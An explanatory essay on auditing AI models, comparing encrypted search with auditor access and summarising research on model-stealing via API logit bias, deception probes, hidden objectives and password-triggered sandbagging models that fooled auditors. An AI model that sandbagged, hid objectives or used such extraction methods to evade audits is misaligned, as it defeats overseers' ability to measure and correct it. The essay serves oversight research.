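Preprocessing greatly reduces the computation in those steps. The a's don't have to be secret, so the server can publish one set for everybody, calculate 344 in advance and give it to Bob as a "hint". When Bob wants something, his phone chooses a new secret key and new errors and sends only the b's, and the server adds up only the b column. In a real scheme each a is a list of about a thousand numbers, so nearly all the work happens before anyone sends a query. This is the idea behind SimplePIR, which Alexandra Henzinger and colleagues published in 2023. For a one-gigabyte database, a client downloads a 121-megabyte hint once and then exchanges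 242 kilobytes per query. Other schemes use preprocessing to avoid going through the whole database for each query. But the hint depends on the contents of the database, so it is awkward to use with a mailbox that changes every few minutes.

Bob's phone could use private retrieval to fetch a row of its encrypted index and then the matching messages. If the phone always fetched the same number of items, the search would not reveal to the server which messages matched. Unlike an ordinary search, this would satisfy the strict guarantee that Knodel and colleagues describe. The main obstacle is the amount of computing and data transfer it would require.

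### Calculating with encrypted photos

Regev's scheme is a simple case of homomorphic encryption. It lets a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by numbers the server knows. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply two encrypted numbers. That is enough in principle to run any program, because a computer can build every operation from additions and multiplications of bits.

In practice the errors grow with each step, especially with multiplication, and the server must regularly run a slow procedure to shrink them. The server also can't stop at the first match, as an ordinary search program would if it needed only one, because it can't detect whether it has found anything.

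Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones since 2024 to recognise landmarks in photos. A small model on the phone finds the part of a picture that may show a landmark and turns it into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar pictures give similar lists. The phone encrypts the list and sends it to Apple. Apple's server has a readable list for each landmark in its database. It computes how similar each one is to the encrypted list by multiplying and adding, as with Bob's four digits. The phone decrypts the scores, picks the best match and stores the name of the landmark with the photo. When the user later types "Eiffel Tower", the search runs on the phone.

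Comparing every photo with every landmark would take too much computing, so Apple divides the landmarks into groups, and the phone searches only the most promising ones. The server can see which groups the phone requests, which reveals something about the photo. To compensate, phones mix in fake requests and send everything through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. Users therefore have to trust that Apple and the relay company don't combine their information. Much like designers of searchable encryption, Apple accepted a little leakage and some trust in an outsider so that searches would take less computing.

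Researchers are also examining encrypted versions of this similarity search, which is known as vector search. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) applies leakage attacks to these encrypted versions.

### Searching for the key-holder

In each of these systems, the server works on behalf of whoever has the key. Song and colleagues' scheme provides "controlled searching", meaning that the server cannot search for a word without the user's authorisation. To find everyone who had written "ransom", a messaging company would need a token for that word from every user, since each has different keys. Curtmola and colleagues extend their scheme to let other people search, but the data's owner decides who can and may later revoke that right. With homomorphic encryption, a company could check an encrypted photo against a list of known abuse images, but the result would be encrypted too, and only the user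 could read it.

In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the result to each photo, and Apple would be able to open the records once an account had about 30 matches. This looks like an exception, because the search would have been for Apple, and a user with something to hide would hardly have consented to it. But it depended on software inside the phone, where the photos are readable, and Apple could plan it because it writes that software. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 after strong objections from security researchers and privacy groups.

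The device can also send a search without the user explicitly asking for one. Apple turned on landmark recognition by default, and some users complained when they found out. The cryptography ensures that only the user's device can read the result, but the software's designer decides when the device sends a request.

In an AI audit, the developer has the key. A developer that wanted to run its model on somebody else's computers without revealing the weights could use homomorphic encryption, if it were fast enough. But an auditor wants to find out something the developer may prefer nobody knew. To search an encrypted model or archive of training data, the auditor would need the developer to issue tokens or decrypt the answers, and the developer could refuse.

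The auditor also has to worry about cheating, because most of these schemes assume a server that follows instructions, even if it tries to learn from the data. Song and colleagues acknowledge that in their basic design a server could omit some results without the user noticing, though further techniques could expose this. A storage company has little reason to do this to a customer, but a developer being audited might gain a lot from it. Godinot and colleagues use private information retrieval to keep a developer from knowing which of its answers an auditor will check. Their protocol still requires the developer to take part, which they assume a regulator can compel.

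## Why do developers withhold internals, and how much would access leak?

Auditors who need a developer's cooperation seldom get it in full. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators could usually question a model and sometimes read its raw reasoning text, but could not examine its weights, activations or gradients. Evaluators also learned little about how the developer had built the model, and often could not verify what they were told. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has read raw reasoning from OpenAI's models but did not get OpenAI's internal test results. OpenAI instead assured METR that those results did not contradict METR's findings. Some access may never be publicly known, because developers usually negotiate it in individual contracts and, as Brundage and colleagues note, outsiders rarely see the terms.

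Leading developers of closed models withhold from the public the weights and activations, the raw reasoning text, most details of the training data, and their logs of what the models do inside the company and for customers.

### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The report gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" (quoted in Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Models are expensive to train, and people who know more about a model can attack it more easily.

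The secrets that developers protect for competitive reasons vary greatly in size. A rival could learn a useful training trick from one sentence. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but they are worth far more to a thief because they contain the result of all the data, computing and research that went into training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense, and can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The main safety argument for secrecy is that a stolen model used this way might help someone carry out cyberattacks or make a biological weapon.

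User privacy is a separate reason, and it applies mainly to logs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats the model and its users' conversations as two secrets with different owners, and describes how to hide both from the cloud company whose computers run the model. To learn how a model behaves in real use, an auditor would have to read some of those conversations or analyze them with software. Users shared them with the developer, probably without considering that an auditor might see them.

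Developers also worry about distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers, without needing the weights. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the model reached an answer. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. Any customer can try to distil a model from its ordinary answers, so an auditor with black-box access adds almost nothing to the risk. An auditor who can collect raw reasoning in bulk adds more.

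### Security levels for weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for weights, according to the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off personal devices |
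| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Except when serving users, weights stay on a network with no outside connection |

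The experts largely agreed about the lower levels. They disagreed about SL4 and SL5, and some doubted that any system could seriously hinder the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of detailed requirements, but that doesn't mean any company meets them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. Developers don't publish their levels, so outsiders mostly have to guess.

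These levels matter for audits because an auditor who can work with the weights poses much the same risk as an employee. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer at that level who gave an auditor access would be taking a risk it already takes with its own staff. RAND mentions third-party auditors, along with employees, as people whose access to internal networks an attacker could exploit.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. If 30 employees have access, giving ten auditors access increases the number by a third. RAND's security levels still require some outside involvement, with external security reviews at SL2 and, at SL3, an elite outside team that gets access to the system's design and code and tries to break in.

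### When a copy escapes

RAND knows of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked and could not be recovered. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted the files online about a week later. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders. The leaks are strong evidence against giving auditors a copy of the weights, but they provide little evidence about the risk of letting auditors run tests on the developer's own machines.

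De facto white-box access avoids handing out copies, because only the results of the auditor's tests leave the developer's computers. Limiting the volume of results makes theft harder still. If an auditor can take out ten megabytes a day, removing one terabyte of weights would take about 270 years. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits, and some thought they would seriously hamper legitimate work. That objection seems weaker for an audit than for a product with millions of users, because an auditor's results are often a few tables and graphs.

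A limit of this kind protects only large secrets. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, is small enough for an engineer to remember. The same is true of many training methods.

### How answers can reveal a model

An outsider can also learn about a model's internals from its answers. In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several OpenAI models through the interface OpenAI sold to programmers.

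They exploited the last step of the computation. Before choosing a token, a language model has a list of internal numbers, whose length is called the model's width. The last layer of weights turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its last layer turns the internal numbers a and b into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

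| Prompt | a, b | "late" | "today" | "lunch" | "train" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can see that the third row is twice the first plus the second. Every later row will also be some combination of the first two, so the width must be two. In a real model the same thing happens after a few thousand rows. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, new rows became combinations of earlier ones after about 2,048, which is the model's width. The rows also reveal the weights of the last layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

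OpenAI's interface did not show the scores. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already the likeliest. If z is a token's score and y the logarithm that the interface returned, then for the likeliest token R and a boosted token i,

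z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The attacker knows everything on the right, so each request reveals four scores relative to R. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs scores for slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes about a million requests.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada model for about $4 and that of babbage for about $12. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200, and they estimated that recovering its last layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI gave them permission, confirmed the results and asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5. They did not extract any GPT-3.5 layers, and they deleted what they had taken from the other models. The last layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers and no immediate practical harm from knowing the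 last one.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, though gradually or unevenly. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's interface as offering the bias setting and the probability of the most likely token. By 2026, the requests the attack relied on no longer worked on major models, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026).

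Tighter interfaces have made the leak smaller and more expensive. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed an interface that reveals only the probability of the token the model produced. Their program repeatedly sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of Braille and emoji, until the same large set of tokens has appeared under many different prompts. It then analyses the probabilities much as Carlini and colleagues did. On 32 open models, its estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exact for four. It also estimated the number of layers from how long a model took to respond to long inputs. Finding the width to a given accuracy took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. A typical run used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. Ellis and colleagues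 tested no commercial models, and the largest model they tried had 30 billion weights.

Hiding the probabilities completely may not be enough if users can still set a bias. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that small rounding errors from adding the bias to a score can affect which token comes out. An attacker can use this to work out the exact scores of a pair of tokens with at most 52 requests. They tested the attack on 11 public models and describe a simple change to the arithmetic that can prevent it.

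### What this means for an auditor's questions

Grey-box access often includes token probabilities, so it could reopen the leak that OpenAI and Google closed. Charnock and colleagues list this risk. But any paying customer could get these probabilities before 2024, and a known auditor under contract is easier to monitor than an anonymous customer.

Activations could leak much more. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. Someone who records the list before and after the multiplication, for enough different inputs, can solve for the matrix with ordinary algebra. If both lists have 4,096 numbers, 4,096 suitable recordings determine nearly 17 million weights. An auditor with unlimited access to raw activations throughout a model could eventually reconstruct much of it. The developer can prevent this by limiting how much activation data the auditor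 receives, or by running the auditor's software on the developer's machines and returning only its conclusions.

Leakage from encrypted search builds up in a similar way. The server that handled Bob's searches could identify "invoice" only after comparing several results. Likewise, someone can work out a model's exact width from a few thousand lists of scores, though a single list reveals nothing about it. To limit leakage, search schemes add false matches and a developer can add random noise to the scores, but either defence makes the answers less useful to the person who asked.

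However, spying is easier for a server's operator than for an auditor. The server receives every search in normal operation, and its operator can analyse the results for years without anyone noticing. An auditor has to send requests, which the developer can count, and a million requests that each boost four unrelated tokens would have no obvious purpose in a safety test. The known attacks on commercial models have also recovered far less than the attacks on encrypted search, which can identify most of what a user looked for.

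### Secrets in the auditor's report

The audit report itself could leak some secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts of a developer's tests may contain details about pathogens, or working methods for getting around a model's safeguards. The usual remedy is to write two versions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted text. The developer could then remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones, so it matters who decides what to cut.

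An auditor who works for several developers might also pass on a useful technique without meaning to. Confidentiality agreements can discourage this but can't make an auditor forget. Companies in other industries accept this risk and routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose similar terms for AI, such as letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict agreement.

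### The case against a police key

Governments have long asked for a way into encrypted messages, and security experts have mostly opposed it. The best-known statement of their case is *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Its 15 authors include Matthew Green, whose work on encrypted reasoning came up earlier.

These proposals for police access to encrypted messages usually work as follows. Alice's phone encrypts her message with a temporary key, then encrypts a copy of that key that only Bob can decrypt. Under the proposal, her phone also encrypts a second copy for the police or an agency they trust. An officer with a warrant can then have the second copy decrypted and read the message. The American government promoted a device of this kind, the Clipper Chip, in the 1990s but eventually gave up on it.

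Abelson and colleagues call this "exceptional access" and make several objections:

- It undoes forward secrecy, the practice of deleting temporary keys after use so that a later theft does not expose old messages. The agency's key has to last, and whoever steals it can read every message it covers.
- In many modern systems the temporary key also proves that nobody has altered the message. Anyone who obtains it can forge messages as well as read them.
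- Hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to add the feature, and each addition could introduce new flaws. Secret use by the police would make those flaws harder to find.
- The keys would attract the best attackers. Owners of very valuable keys normally keep them offline or split them among several people, but the police want quick access.
- Thousands of police agencies around the world would want to use the system, including those of governments that persecute their critics.

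Wiretapping systems had already failed in this way. For about ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used a wiretapping feature in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The feature had come with an upgrade, but Vodafone had not bought it and so lacked the tools for checking who used it. The spying was discovered only when some text messages failed to arrive. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the tapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

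Many companies keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and investigators can demand them. Abelson and colleagues say this does not scale to the whole internet, but they concede, importantly for audits, that it works tolerably well within a company or in a well-regulated industry in one country.

### Does the argument apply to auditors?

Auditing a model is more like searching a company laptop than giving police a key to encrypted messages. A police key could expose the private messages of billions of people, while an audit usually concerns one developer and a few models. An audit also doesn't require a new key, because the developer can already read its own weights and uses them on the computers that serve its customers. Giving an auditor access adds one more way to reach weights that many employees and machines can already reach.

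Auditing a model also involves far fewer people than searching encrypted messages, at least for now. A developer can vet ten auditors, but a messaging company could not vet every police force in the world. This advantage would shrink if many governments insisted on their own audit teams. An audit firm with logins for all the leading developers would also become the kind of concentrated target that Abelson and colleagues describe.

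An audit can end, whereas police want access to messages at any time and without the suspect's knowledge. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, escorts for auditors, and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. Auditors could also do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site testing the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. If developers build remote access instead, the Greek case suggests they should remove it after each audit or, at the very least, not leave it installed without checking who uses it.

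The possible harm counts more heavily against access. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot revoke the thief's access to them. Any dangerous knowledge in the model stays dangerous even after better models have reduced its commercial value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend SL4 or SL5 for models with such knowledge, and suggest the developer may want to keep the weights where its own staff cannot directly read them. (Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, sells security services, and its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report.) An auditor of such a model should probably get no more direct access than the developer's own engineers, and might have to work through a secure enclave.

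The danger is smaller for most other internals. A thief who obtains an auditor's notes on the training data or internal test results gets valuable information, and perhaps some hints for getting around safeguards, but not the model. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to refuse auditors a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse them supervised tests or documents.

Users' conversations are the exception, because the objections of Abelson and colleagues apply to them almost unchanged. If a developer that normally deletes conversations after a month has to keep them for a year so that auditors can examine them, a thief could take a year's worth instead of a month's. This would expose the users, who have no say in the audit. A developer could reduce this risk by giving auditors a small sample with names removed, or by running the auditors' searches itself before it deletes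 the conversations.

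## How much does an auditor miss without the internals?

Access to a model's internals carries some risk, so it matters how much more auditors find with it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors would find much more. An auditor can use gradients to build stronger attacks on a model's safeguards. Activations may show that a model is using information it never mentions, and fine-tuning can bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove. Training data and internal records help the auditor decide where to look.

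One of their examples is a model that may change its answers to please conservatives or liberals. By asking questions, an auditor can find examples of this pandering but can never rule it out, because there are always more questions to ask. If nobody could tell from the model's activations which side a user was on, that would be much stronger evidence against pandering, because the model could hardly adjust its answers to something it doesn't represent.

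Casper and colleagues surveyed existing research and did not compare auditors with and without access to the model's internals on the same problem. Others have since made that comparison, with mixed results.

### Varying access, data and computing power

The most systematic comparison comes from Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how much computing power it could use. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit question from the information it received. They measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe. They tested each combination of the three resources 64 times with different random choices.

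At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. At higher levels, it received the score or probabilities behind that answer, then the activations of the last hidden layer (the stage of computation just before the output), and then those of earlier layers.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. They scored the probes by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. If a probe estimated the 0.15 gap as 0.12, it would be off by 0.03.

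More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 weights, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the model's outputs define the gap, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. An auditor who compares approval rates for 50 people from each group can expect a random error of up to about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, that error falls to about 1 point.

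Casper and colleagues point out that a model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. It might approve two groups equally often but reject them for different reasons. The fairness task doesn't test whether an auditor could detect this kind of bias.

### Catching a substituted answer

The second task was to catch a developer who secretly reports the model's prediction for a different input from the one the auditor asked about. For example, the auditor might ask about an applicant whom the model rejects, and the developer might send back the model's approval of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues made each substitute hard to spot by choosing an input that was close to the original and for which the model was about equally confident in its prediction.

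They scored this task by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a fake with an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

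When the probe received only the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of data or computing power, because the word "approved" doesn't show which applicant it refers to. Adding the score behind the prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05. The average with full access was only about 0.69, although this includes probes that had very little data.

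The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. Goyal and colleagues tried a simpler version in which the developer substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The model's scores for these inputs were close to the cutoff between the two predictions, so an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the score alone. In both versions, the developer handed over genuine activations from the substituted input. A developer might instead try to invent activations that matched the original question, though the researchers expect that to be harder than changing an answer.

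### Detecting lies

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asks one of them whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". Separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

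Some lies are easy to spot from the text. For example, Llama described Bishkek as "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". The table shows the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the auditor gets | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Summary of token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
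| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see, the one nearest the output. Computing power mattered little. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a basic statistical method, did about as well as the best probes.

Even a detector that scores 0.98 would give an auditor looking for rare lies mostly false alarms. With typical score distributions, it might catch 93% of lies while wrongly flagging 7% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, the auditor would get about 75 false alarms for every lie caught.

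### The exchange rate between access and data

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can do equally well with less of one and more of the other. In the table, an auditor with only the reply text scores 0.86 after 3,000 transcripts. The table's figures imply that an auditor who also has the token probabilities would reach that score with roughly 800, so the text-only auditor needs almost four times as much data.

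On average, access to one hidden layer helps the auditor more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts. The auditor scores 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, but only 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Extra transcripts also help less as they accumulate. Going from 1,000 to 1,800 added 0.020 to the score, while the next 1,200 added only 0.013. On that trend, the auditor might need well over 10,000 transcripts to make up for the missing layer, if it can do so at all.

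Adding more layers reduces the number of transcripts needed but improves the score little. Six layers with 560 transcripts do as well as one layer with 3,000, so the five extra layers replace about four fifths of the data. Both combinations score 0.98, which leaves little room for improvement.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
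|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 |

On Gemma, 30 times as much data almost exactly makes up for not seeing the hidden layer. On Mistral, about nine times as much would be enough. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer don't come close to making up for it. A regulator who had tested only Gemma might wrongly conclude that Qwen's developers could also offer auditors more data instead of access.

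The trade also works only if the auditor can get labelled data. Asking a model 3,000 questions is easy, but the auditor can't train a probe without knowing which replies are lies. The researchers here knew because they had arranged the lies themselves.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A real auditor would often be looking for a kind of lie that nobody had collected examples of. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the trained probes on three kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. In the first, the user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely claims not to know the answer to a question. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about dangerous subjects. In the third, the model lies about its own character.

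With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Probes that used hidden layers did slightly worse on average with more training data, probably because they learned details specific to the familiar lies.

Full access still beat the reply text alone in all eight of the paper's comparisons between them. On the multiple-choice lies, however, token probabilities without any hidden layers worked best for Llama and Mistral. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect may learn more from a few simple measurements than from thousands of activations.

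The original task may also have made hidden layers look more useful than they are. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly detected traces of the instruction to deceive in the activations, rather than the lying itself. An auditor who could read the instructions would not need a probe to detect them. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, notes that models may represent different forms of deception differently, and recommends more flexible probes and more varied examples.

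### Finding a hidden objective

The best-known evidence in favour of access is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored answers, and not to reveal that this was its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues recount that the teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through a programming interface (API) failed.

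This is suggestive, but only one team worked without access, and a different team might have done better. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. That matters because a developer can let auditors search its training data without exposing the weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

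With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three additions that helped most used only text. Having the target model continue raw text outside the chat format raised success to 58.0%. Having it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its answer raised it to 51.6%. In all three, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat.

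White-box tools did worse. One, called steering, added a pattern associated with honesty to the activations. This cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because the models produced false confessions that the agent then followed up. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, were occasionally useful. They helped the agent identify one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat and 15 of 16 with the best text-only tools.

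The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The comparison was not entirely fair to either kind of tool. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and text completion was particularly effective on those, reaching 86.6% in one group. But such narrow training also tends to leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which should help white-box tools. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had useful evidence from the internals but drew the wrong conclusion. A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

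Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying they knew it. In two of three settings, the models revealed the secret over 90% of the time when made to continue a sentence such as "My secret is:" or write the user's side of the conversation. Reading the activations also helped, but less. When a model refuses to answer, it doesn't need to use the secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at that moment.

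In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked far more effective on one kind of model, trained to give hints about a secret word. Almost all of these models' training examples related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it. The advantage shrank once Cywiński and colleagues added unrelated conversations to the training data.

Some of these text-only techniques require more control than a standard interface offers. The auditor may have to write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format, and a developer can block both. The auditor would therefore still need the developer's cooperation, but not access to the model's weights or activations.

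### Models that underperform on purpose

An auditor who tests for dangerous abilities needs the model to try its best. A dangerous model that deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, would look harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

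One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a kind of password. One of these, Cedar, had 70 billion weights but imitated the answers of a model with 8 billion. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct number, with it. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was a list of available tools indented with two spaces instead of four, which an auditor would be very unlikely to try by accident.

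The other three models were benign, though two had odd behaviors meant to attract suspicion. The third, Yew, was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

A second team put 160 hours of work into telling the five models apart. It had the weights and could read activations, but it could not yet train the models or use gradients. It relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it classified only one model correctly. It declared Cedar the only model fit to release and gave a 95% chance that Yew was underperforming. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had copied them from a model that really was weaker.

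Deception probes would have helped, because they gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to innocent habits, such as using too many double negatives, and scored Oak no higher for deception when it was underperforming than when it was not.

Training worked better. In a second round, the team could fine-tune a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its scores jumped. Cedar's did, and the team identified it. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it and finished with two of the five correct. A difficulty was that innocent models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a science test.

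But an auditor can measure how dangerous a model could be without proving that it was hiding anything. Training on one correct answer brought out the full ability of both underperforming models, which is what the auditor needs to measure. The developer could run this training and return the new scores, so the auditor wouldn't need to see the weights. The main uncertainty is whether this would work on a model that had learned to underperform for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than such a model.

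### How the 2024 argument has held up

Later evidence most strongly supports what Casper and colleagues said about fine-tuning, which worked in the sandbagging tests where transcripts and prompts had failed. The 2025 experiment also supports their case for access to training data and other records, although nobody has properly separated the effect of records from that of weights. Records might have settled the sandbagging game immediately, since they would have shown that someone had trained Cedar to copy a smaller model.

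The case for reading activations is weaker. Activations help a lot when the auditor already has examples of the fault, as with the familiar lies, but they have been much less reliable for finding unfamiliar ones. *Telling FIBS* describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and text-only monitors as mixed. Probes did as well or better in several studies, including one on models that give deliberately false answers to dangerous requests, but white-box tools brought no overall benefit in AuditBench.

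In the pandering example, failing to find a user's politics in the activations would offer only limited reassurance, because the probe may have been poor. Probes missed Oak's underperformance, for instance.

None of the later studies described here directly tests the claim about gradients. Casper and colleagues themselves noted that some of the most effective attacks on closed models were developed using gradients from an open model and then tried on the closed one. An outside auditor can also use this method.

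### Which audit questions resemble searching ciphertext?

A server without the key cannot find "invoice" in encrypted messages, however many it collects. Similarly, an auditor cannot answer a question about a model if its outputs would look the same whatever the true answer was. The substituted prediction is the clearest example, with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, at every amount of data. A model like Cedar is nearly as hard to audit. If it imitated the weaker model perfectly, an auditor without the password could not expose it with any number of questions.

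A hidden trigger is slightly different, because a single question containing it would reveal it. But a vocabulary of 2,000 words allows 8 billion three-word phrases, so an auditor who has no idea what to look for will probably never find the right one.

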